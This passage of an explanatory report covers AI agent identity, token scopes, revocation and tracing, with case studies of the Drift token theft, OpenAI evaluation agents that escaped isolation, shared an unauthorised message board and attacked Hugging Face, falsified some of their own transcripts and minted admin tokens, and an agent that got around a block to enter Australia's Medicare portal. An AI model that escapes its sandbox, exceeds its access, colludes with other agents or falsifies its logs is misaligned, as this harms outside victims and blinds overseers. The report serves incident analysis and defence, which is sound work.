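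NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February. The planned project would demonstrate how to apply identity standards to software agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November. A demonstration could help companies agree on one way to use the existing standards, but a concept paper imposes no duties.

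### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Many permissions belong to an integration, a program that connects two services and keeps working after the person who approved it logs off. Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites, had such permissions for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy data from those accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports, citing Google, that the attack did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform.

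| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Theft from Salesforce accounts begins |
| 9 August | Attackers open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email integration |
| 18 August | Last known date of the theft from Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft tells customers of a "security issue" and asks them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google warns that attackers used stolen tokens to take large amounts of data |
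| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft also affected tokens for Drift's email integration |

A Google analyst put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. That is an upper estimate of how many organisations the attackers reached through one supplier, and it gives little indication of how much each lost. Each organisation had approved the connection at some point, and the tokens then worked for whoever had them, so the attack did not require any of the organisations to make a mistake in August.

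ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records the attackers copied. The attackers were looking for further credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud and to the data service Snowflake. To make the theft harder to detect, they deleted their query jobs.

The number of people who needed a warning grew at each stage. Salesloft addressed its first notice to customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Krebs on Security dates the notice to 20 August, while Field Effect says Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cancelled all Drift connections to Salesforce the next day. A customer who took the notice for routine maintenance might have reconnected Drift without checking for missing data. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data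 Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google later told customers using any Drift integration to treat their tokens as compromised. That warning came 19 days after the attackers opened some customers' mailboxes on 9 August.

Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift Tokens Enable Data Theft Across Integrations* went further and advised firms using Drift to replace the credentials of every outside application connected to it. These firms also had to search the stolen records for secrets. If a firm's own customer had pasted a cloud key into a support request, the firm had to warn that customer, who may never have heard of Drift. To send these warnings, a firm needs to know which integrations it has approved, what each can read, and whose secrets are in the data. A list of tokens, if someone has kept one, can show the first two, but finding the third requires searching the records.

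If Drift had access it did not need, narrower tokens would have reduced the theft. For example, a chatbot that only adds new sales contacts does not need to read support cases. Proof of possession would have stopped thieves who copied only the tokens, but not if Salesloft stored the private keys with the tokens and the thieves took both.

### How often to ask

Narrow permissions take up users' time and attention. Suppose Dana's agent takes 240 actions in its hour and asks her to approve each one. At ten seconds per request, she would spend 40 minutes on approvals, and would probably soon stop reading them. Someone who later saw 240 approvals in the log could conclude that she had supervised the agent much more closely than she did.

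The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that repeated requests for approval are one of the biggest difficulties companies have in using it, though they cite complaints, not measurements. They have announced a feature called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an administrator approve a tool server once for everyone whose role allows it. A firm with 500 employees and eight servers would need eight approvals instead of up to 4,000. The feature also gives the administrator a single record of who has access to what, and prevents employees from connecting a private account to a work tool by mistake. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting it.

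But a role is broader than a task. If Dana's role covers 40 repositories, an agent that inherits it can reach all 40 unless something else narrows its access. Employees also lose the approval screen, where some might have noticed a connection they did not want. Central approval is a good way to decide which tools a firm allows, but it does not replace a limited token for each job.

The firm can limit separate approval requests to actions that are hard to undo. A repository keeps old versions, so Dana can reverse a bad edit, and a single approval for one repository and one hour is enough for most of the work. Publishing the new code to customers, sending an email or making a payment should require a separate request that states exactly what will happen. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as described in *Provable Authority*, does this for purchases by having the user sign a mandate that includes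 a hash of the transaction. If the agent changes the price or the item after Dana signs, the hash no longer matches.

An integration such as Drift cannot rely on a person to approve each action, because it runs for months with nobody watching. Its scope therefore has to be narrow from the start, and its permission should expire unless somebody renews it. Renewal brings back some of the approval work, but one approval every three months for each integration is much less work than one for every action. Renewal also forces the firm to find an employee who still knows what the integration is for.

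## Tracing an agent's action and withdrawing access

An expired permission stops an agent from acting again but doesn't show who instructed its earlier actions. Suppose a supplier to the firm in the invented chain finds that a program copied the supplier's private price list at 10:12 one Tuesday in June. The supplier has a line in a server log but doesn't know who sent the program. To find out, somebody has to trace the hand-offs back from the action to the person who gave the instruction.

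### Six steps back

| Question | Record that answers it | Who holds it | When it tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which network address made the request? | Server log, then the record of who was renting that address | Supplier, then a cloud company | Often after 30 to 90 days |
| Which credential did it use? | Login log, or the list of tokens issued | Supplier, or whoever issued the token | Often after 30 to 90 days |
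| Which agent run held the credential? | Transcript of the run, with every tool call | The firm running the agent | When the temporary machine shuts down, unless someone saves a copy |
| Which model version chose the action? | Request log, matched by request number | Model provider | At once under zero data retention, otherwise when the provider's period ends |
| Whose account was it? | Customer and billing records | Model provider | Usually after some years |
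| Who was in charge? | The instruction and any approval | The firm running the agent | When someone clears the chat or closes the task |

These retention periods are common settings, but each company chooses its own. The supplier holds only the first log and perhaps the second. The other logs belong to companies that have no obligation to help and may refuse to hand over customer data without a court order. The supplier also needs an exact time, because a cloud company can give the same address to another customer minutes later. If the cloud company deletes its address records after 30 days and the supplier notices the copying after 31, the trace may end at the first step, even if every later record is intact.

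### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using agents it had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on the Hugging Face registry. The agents got into parts of the registry's systems between 11 and 13 July.

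Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had revoked the affected credentials and told the police, but did not know which model had driven the agents. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on a third party's code sandbox, then matched them with its own platform's logs, which covered only what happened on its own machines.

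The first two steps of a backward trace would have led to innocent people. The agents had launched the attack from an application belonging to another company's customer, so the network address pointed there. They had also used Hugging Face users' credentials, which those users had exposed on the internet.

OpenAI had its own evidence of the agents' activity but did not recognise what it meant. According to its technical report of August 2026, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the server that supplied the agents with software packages. They took it offline, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.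 OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. Two of the credentials matched ones it had cancelled after the attack, and its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server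 and the same outside account. On 20 July, these matches led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack, nine days after the agents first got in and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

The credential step was also weak inside OpenAI, where many research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so it could not be used to tell which agent had done what. METR's investigators instead used the transcripts to trace messages to individual agents. To test how complete the transcripts were, they looked for the action that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

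That is a high share for an incident of this size, but the records had other faults. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified their own entries. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, though METR could not rule out better forgeries. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Even with this much material, the two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for answers to their test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software scored it.

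OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove confidential details from the report. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. But the scope excluded OpenAI's response, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

### The Medicare statistics portal

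A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a government website in Australia. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After one agency's site blocked its access to some data, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public statistics and internal files. The government believes no personal data was involved.

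Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. All times are Australian, so the breach falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
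| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the American date to OpenAI's notice. It adds that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September.

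OpenAI had custody of the model, the run and the transcript, while Services Australia had only the portal and its logs. Services Australia noticed nothing, so nobody traced the action from the portal back to the model. OpenAI found it by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. Such a search works only if the developer has kept the transcripts. Anthropic ran a similar search after the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no comparable cases on Australian sites.

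The delay put the victim's evidence at risk. If Services Australia had deleted its server logs after 30 days, the logs would have been gone before OpenAI found the breach. If it had kept them for 90 days, its staff would have had a week left to save the logs when the email arrived, and two days left when they confirmed the flaw.

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI explained the time between discovery and notice by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes a security team's time. But the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and OpenAI could have done the same in August with a warning that its work was unfinished. Its choice of inbox added another day and a half to the delay. The government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from one agency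 to the Prime Minister's office. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to explain why government systems missed the breach.

OpenAI was much faster in a later case. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models during tests and receives an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had let OpenAI inform the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access.

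### How long a revoked token keeps working

Once someone has traced an action to an agent, the next step is to withdraw the agent's permissions. Revoking a token before it expires works only if the revocation status reaches the service receiving the token.

Many services accept self-contained tokens like Dana's, which a repository can check without contacting the login server. The check is fast and still works if the login server fails, but the repository will accept a token that the login server revoked a minute ago.

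Suppose Dana's coding agent receives a token at 10:00 that lasts 60 minutes. At 10:20 she sees the agent deleting files and revokes its access, but the repository never checks a revocation list. The token works until 11:00:

exposure = lifetime − age at revocation = 60 − 20 = 40 minutes

At its earlier pace of 240 actions an hour, the agent could take 160 more. If people revoke tokens at random moments, the average exposure is 30 minutes and the longest is just under 60.

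Tokens that the agent has already passed on can last even longer if the login server did not apply Dana's time limit at each exchange. The login server can put the same grant number in every token that derives from Dana's approval, so that services can block them all by rejecting that number. Macaroons make this simpler, because a repository that stops accepting permission 17 also stops accepting every narrower copy of it.

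The firm can shorten the exposure at some cost:

| Design | Longest use after revocation | Cost for one busy agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no check | 60 minutes | 1 renewal an hour |
| 5-minute token, no check | 5 minutes | 12 renewals an hour |
| 60-minute token, online check that the service remembers for a minute | 1 minute | Up to 60 checks an hour |
| 60-minute token, online check of every request | Almost none | 240 checks an hour, and work stops if the login server does |

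Five-minute tokens are a sensible default for most agents because they need no changes at the receiving service. Payments and deletions justify an online check every time. Neither design helps if the agent also holds a refresh token that nobody has cancelled, because the agent can keep requesting new access tokens.

Revoking a leaked credential also requires somebody to know about the leak. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and all of them still worked. Automatic expiry would have disabled them even if nobody had noticed the leak. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code, and recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

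### What to withdraw first

The order matters because an agent that is still running can obtain new credentials while people cancel the old ones. A workable sequence is:

1. Stop the agent's runs, cut their network connections and preserve their logs.
2. Cancel the grants and refresh tokens that let the agent obtain new tokens.
3. Reject the tokens already issued, including those it passed to other agents.
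4. Remove the accounts, programs and servers it created.
5. Replace every password and signing key it could have read.
6. Tell the owners of any outside credentials it found, so that they can cancel them.
7. Lock the model version until someone understands what it did.

In OpenAI's July response, some of these steps came late. On 5 July it revoked the agents' credentials, and it rebuilt the package server without the shared credential. It then restarted the evaluations, and on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by another route. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found a signing key left over from the earlier intrusion and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. Cancelling individual tokens achieved little while that key remained valid.

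On 20 July OpenAI stopped the evaluation, cut most outgoing traffic, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked their weights. Six days later it found one more checkpoint still in use, which a complete inventory of copies would have listed.

Withdrawing an agent's access does not undo everything it has already done. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and cancelling a credential does not delete the copies. Nor can it undo sending an email or posting a password in public. A payment may be reversible, but only if the bank or the recipient agrees. A less familiar problem is that access can affect what a model learns in training. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the attack was trained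 during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. If the model learned to look for such channels then, closing one of them would not remove that tendency. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and stopped training models derived from them.

### What the law required in 2026

Most of the relevant legal duties either had not started in 2026 or did not clearly cover these cases.

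| Law | Duty | Deadline or period | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers keep the automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | 15 days, or as little as two for the gravest | In practice waits for the same dates |
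| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
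| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The definitions leave out much of what agents did in 2026. Under the EU Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. An agent that reads aggregate health statistics probably does none of these. The five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights in the EU's Code of Practice also covers other serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face and Medicare cases both happened during internal tests.

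California's definition mostly requires injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that falsified their transcripts might come close to meeting these conditions, but lawyers could dispute each one.

These laws also require developers to report to an authority, not to the victim, so a developer could tell California's emergency office on time without telling the website's owner. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer establishes that an incident has occurred, so a company that spends a month validating the facts might still meet it. California's period starts at discovery, which is harder to postpone. If California's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by late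 August.

Australia had no such duty at the time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including compulsory reporting by a fixed deadline. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties. This is a sensible trade because only OpenAI knew about the breach, and a heavy penalty for admitting one would give the next developer a reason not to search its transcripts. The government had not said what the deadline would be.

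### Developer, deployer and contractor

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agent, so it could not blame anyone else for the agent's conduct. It could still blame others for the weaknesses the agents exploited. The package server had a flaw its maker did not know about, Hugging Face's users had exposed their credentials, and Services Australia's portal was vulnerable. These weaknesses explain how the agents got in, but not why they were trying to.

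Tracing an agent's action is more complicated when an outside contractor helps test the model, because custody is split. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run with Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models for their developers. If the contractor calls the model through an API, the developer holds the weights and the request log, while the contractor holds the test environment and the record of outgoing traffic. The company the agent reaches sees only an unknown visitor. The contractor is best placed to notice that the agent has left the test, and the developer is best placed to explain what the model was doing.

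Each party then has a plausible defence:

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and safeguards | The contractor, for a test environment that let the agent out |
| Contractor | The test environment and its network limits | The developer, for a model that ignored its instructions or for a faulty specification |
| Deployer, when a customer uses the model | The task, the tools and the credentials | The developer for the model's behaviour, the contractor for failing to find the fault in testing |

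The two companies can settle most of this in advance in their contract, which should specify who watches the outgoing traffic, who may stop a run without asking, who keeps the transcripts and for how long, and who tells an outside company that an agent has reached it. Notification is easy to forget because the outside company is not a party to the contract. As with a theft of weights, the two companies' reporting periods can run one after the other, and both can end without anyone having to contact the victim.

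The contract should also let outside investigators see both companies' records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish which models took part in an incident, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A contractor's network log and a developer's transcript each contain only part of that information.

Criminal law has been of little help so far. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but its federal police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing such harm. A case would then depend on what the company did to stop the agent rather than on what the agent intended. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody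 should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". With a contractor involved, prosecutors would still have to decide which company had the duty to prevent the harm.

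## Finding the weakest link in the whole chain

To decide which company should have prevented an incident, an investigator needs records from several parties and can combine them only where they share an identifier. Each party in the invented chain uses its own labels, so the investigator must match records six times to trace one edit by the firm's agent back to the servers the laboratory rents.

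### From one edit back to the servers

| Link | Identifier | Next identifier towards the edit | Does one record normally hold both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Serial number | Cluster | Usually, in the operator's stock list |
| Computing capacity | Cluster (a named group of servers) | Tenant account | Yes, in the operator's rental log |
| Rental | Tenant account | Model hash | Rarely, because the operator may be unable to read the tenant's files |
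| Weights | Model hash | API account | Rarely, because the request log gives a version name instead of a hash |
| API access | API account | Agent token | No, because the laboratory never receives the token for the repository |
| Permission to edit | Agent token | The edit | Partly, because some logs drop the names of the programs that acted |

The operator keeps the first two pairs because it needs them to repair machines and send bills. Few companies need the other four for daily business, so they usually exist only if someone planned for an investigation.

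Suppose each of the six joins succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a full trace succeeds is then

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

If a trace had six joins and each succeeded 95% of the time independently, about one trace in four would break somewhere, even though every holder could truthfully report a 95% success rate. Each join would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time for the whole trace to succeed 95% of the time. Real joins also fail together. After 90 days, the repository's log, the agent's transcript and the laboratory's request log may all have passed their deletion dates, so an investigator who started after that would lose several joins at once.

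Many investigations need only part of the chain. For example, a firm needs the last two joins to find out which model request led its agent to delete a file, while an export inspector needs the first two to find out who uses a server.

### How strong is the chain?

The failure chances in this table are invented. Each is the chance that custody breaks at that link within a year, and the failures are independent.

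| Link | Chance of failure | Chance of at least one failure in the chain if this link's chance is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1% | 34.6% |
| Computing capacity | 2% | 34.3% |
| Rental | 5% | 33.3% |
| Weights | 2% | 34.3% |
| API access | 10% | 31.4% |
| Permission to edit | 20% | 26.8% |

With the original figures, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 35%

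The whole chain fails more often than its worst link, which fails 20% of the time. The saying about the weakest link is more useful as a guide to where to look first. Halving the worst link's chance of failure lowers the whole chain's to about 27%, while halving the smallest chance barely changes it.

Even so, repairing a stronger link may give more protection per euro. Halving the agent's failure chance lowers the total chance of failure by 8.1 percentage points, and halving the API's lowers it by 3.6. The API repair is therefore better value if the agent repair costs more than about 2.25 times as much.

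The 35% also assumes that the links fail independently. If the other links failed only in years when the agent link failed too, the total would be 20%, and the saying would be exactly right. If no two links failed in the same year, the total would be 40%, the sum of all six chances.

A shared cause can therefore lower the chance that any link fails while making it far more likely that all of them fail together. If the six links failed independently, the chance of all six failing in the same year would be about four in a billion. If all six records depended on one signing key, and a thief had a 1% chance of stealing it, the chance of losing all six would be at least 1%.

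*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hardware example. A state would struggle to tamper with thousands of finished chips one by one, but a backdoor it inserted during design, packaging or fabrication could affect a whole production run. Such a backdoor might defeat the timing check used to verify a chip's location, the protection of weights in its memory and its attestation of which model it is running.

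Later checks can make up for earlier failures. Suppose a colleague reviews the agent's edits before they reach customers and catches three-quarters of the failures. The agent link's chance of failure falls from 20% to 5%, and the whole chain's falls to about 23%, a bigger improvement than halving the original 20% would bring. The later check has to use different evidence, because a second inspection adds little if the same dummy servers can fool both.

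### Two routes to one model

An attacker with a single goal needs to break only some of the links. An attack graph shows the steps towards that goal and marks which are required and which are alternatives. In this graph for stealing a model, the percentages are invented chances that the attacker succeeds at each step.

```
Use a copy or an imitation of the laboratory's model
needs BOTH
|-- chips to run it ............................. 90%
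|-- the model, by EITHER route
    |-- Route A: steal the weights (needs ALL)
    |   |-- reach a stored copy ................. 20%
    |   |-- obtain it in readable form .......... 25%
    |   |-- get the file out unnoticed .......... 40%
    |-- Route B: copy it through the API (needs ALL)
        |-- open enough accounts ................ 90%
        |-- collect enough answers in time ...... 60%
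        |-- train a new model on them ........... 80%
```

Route A succeeds 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40) and Route B succeeds about 43% of the time (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80). An attacker who tries both routes and also needs the chips succeeds about 40% of the time.

An attacker has to complete every step of a route, so one strong defence can block it. But the attacker can choose another route, so the overall chance of success depends mostly on the easier one. If the laboratory halves the chance that a thief reaches a stored copy, the attacker's overall chance falls only from 40% to 39%. If it halves the chance of collecting enough answers, for example by finding fraudulent accounts sooner, the overall chance falls to about 21%. Halving the chance of getting chips lowers it to 20%, because both routes need them, but this would be hard to achieve, since running a model takes far fewer chips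 than training one.

The laboratory still has reason to protect its weights, because Route A gives the thief the model itself, while Route B produces an imitation that may be much worse. A laboratory that mainly fears someone removing the model's safeguards might reasonably spend more on blocking Route A despite the 2%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to states that might cheat on a treaty. A state trying to avoid detection would break the rules where inspectors are least likely to notice, so their overall chance of catching it is roughly their chance at that point. The paper allows for exceptions, because the least visible violation may cost too much, and a state may combine several small violations. The weakest-link saying therefore works best against an opponent who knows the whole chain and can choose where to attack.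 The 35% calculation is a better guide for misplaced drives and expired logs, which can occur at any link.

### Why a holder spends too little

A weak link often stays weak because its holder would bear little of the loss. Varian (2004) models this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Both economists distinguish three ways people's efforts can combine to protect something. Under "total effort", protection depends on the sum of their efforts, as when several people strengthen one wall. Under "weakest link", it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers enter at the wall's lowest point. Under "best shot", it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

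In the weakest-link case with two holders, holder *i* chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the chance that the system holds, vᵢ is what holder *i* gains if it does, and cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort. Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the unit before, so a holder stops when the next unit costs more than it is worth.

Suppose a laboratory would lose €100 million if someone stole its weights from the operator's building, and the operator would lose €5 million. Each unit of effort costs either of them €1 million, and the chance of theft is e⁻ˣ, where x is the smaller of the two efforts. A holder acting alone would accept a chance of theft equal to its cost per unit divided by its possible loss. The laboratory would accept 1% (1 ÷ 100) and the operator 20% (1 ÷ 5). The actual chance is 20% because the operator makes the smaller effort.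 The laboratory gains nothing by trying harder than the operator, so it cuts its effort to match.

Together they would lose €105 million, and an extra unit of effort from both costs €2 million. The pair therefore does best when the chance of theft is 2 ÷ 105, or 1.9%. If each stood to lose €52.5 million, each would choose that level without outside pressure, so the underinvestment in this example comes from unequal losses. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more holders join, because a longer chain is more likely to include a holder with little to lose or high costs.

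If the operator expects the laboratory to do nothing, the operator has no reason to act either, so both may settle at any level of precaution up to the one that leaves a 20% chance of theft. Varian finds that this problem disappears when one holder acts first and the other can see what it did. Experiments reported in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) strongly supported the theory when participants moved in turn, but participants who moved at the same time made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Companies may behave differently from people in an experiment, but the result is a reason to let holders see evidence of each other's precautions.

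Unequal losses are more dangerous when there is an attacker. In Varian's model of attack and defence, each side has a ratio: its cost per unit of effort divided by what the defender would lose or the attacker would gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower than its own. A thief who would gain €100 million and pays €2 million per unit of effort has a ratio of 0.02. The thief would give up against the laboratory, whose ratio is 0.01, but would keep going against the operator, whose ratio is 0.2.

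The laboratory can partly escape this problem by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to protected machines, so that its own work can replace some of the operator's. The case then becomes more like total effort, in which Varian finds that the holder with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. The operator would free-ride, but the laboratory would be better protected.

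### Liability, audit, contracts and insurance

A court could hold the operator liable for the laboratory's loss. Under strict liability, the operator would pay after every theft, however careful it had been. Because the laboratory would be fully compensated, it would have no financial reason to protect its side, and in a weakest-link system its neglect alone could cause a theft. Varian therefore favours a negligence rule, under which a holder pays only if it took less care than a set standard.

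In the example, a court would set the standard at about four units of effort, which reduces the chance of theft to 1.9%. Meeting it would cost the operator about €4.1 million, including its own remaining risk. If the operator stayed at its old level, it would spend €1.6 million on precautions and face an expected loss of €21 million (20% of €105 million). The rule works only if the court has records to establish how much care each party took and the operator can pay damages, so it would do little to deter a front company with no assets.

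**Audit.** An auditor can check precautions before anything goes wrong. For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could extend the work of BIS, which has few staff for the number of chips in circulation. No system for accrediting them exists yet. Ansari cites a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and the framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible. Today's auditors can find missing records and careless holders, but they offer less protection against a holder determined to deceive them. An auditor whom the holder chooses and pays also has a reason not to look closely.

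**Contract terms.** The laboratory can write a standard of care into its contract with the operator and require the operator to pass the same terms on to its repairers and resellers. This needs no new law, and the terms can be specific, such as a requirement to keep logs for a year. But any holder may fail to pass them on. If each holder passes them on nine times in ten, they survive five hand-offs only 59% of the time. The laboratory also has no contract with the last holder, so it may have to rely on someone in between to enforce the terms.

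An insurance policy pays for a loss without preventing it. An insured operator may take less care unless the insurer inspects its site or charges careless customers more. Insurers also struggle to cover losses that share a cause. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all 1,000 depend on one chip design that has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in a year when the design fails. The insurer may exclude such failures from the policy, which would leave customers without cover for the worst case.

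For the hypothetical operator, the most practical combination is a contract that sets the standard, an independent auditor who checks whether the operator meets it, and damages if the operator doesn't. Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk, but it is a poor substitute for the other three.

### Proposals to join the records

The easiest improvement is for each holder to save one more identifier. The firm's agent software can store the laboratory's request number next to the agent's token identifier. The laboratory can add the model's hash to its request log and the rental account to its inventory of copies. An investigator could go from one holder to the next without any holder opening its full records to the others.

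Some proposals would create joined records automatically. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison describes a product from her employer, EQTY Lab, that uses protected hardware to link hashes of a model's data and code to where the work ran and who ran it. In a medical-imaging demonstration, the record showed that the work ran on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina. She puts the computing overhead at 10%, but these are all the vendor's claims. The record could link a model to a cluster and a person, but it does not cover who owned the chips before or what an agent later did with the model.

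*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes encrypted connections between chips to verify which of them form a cluster. Combined with serial numbers, this would strengthen the first join in the table. Chip makers might also want such hardware for their own reasons. It could help Nvidia, for example, stop the customers who breach its terms by connecting large numbers of its gaming chips to train AI.

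Combining records could reveal activity that no single record holder can see. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could split the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If these jobs ran at different cloud companies, each company might see only a customer below the reporting threshold.

Some of these proposals are not close to use. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least mature. A chip registry needs engineering work but no basic research. Counters inside a chip that reliably record how much computing the chip does would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

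A registry would also miss many chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total, though a search that included small sites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That is 13 times the number that triggers the data-centre rule. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

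They also compare eight proposals for international agreements. Most include a chip registry, but only two include identity checks by companies that rent out computing capacity. Under a treaty without those checks, governments could know where a cluster is without knowing who rents it.

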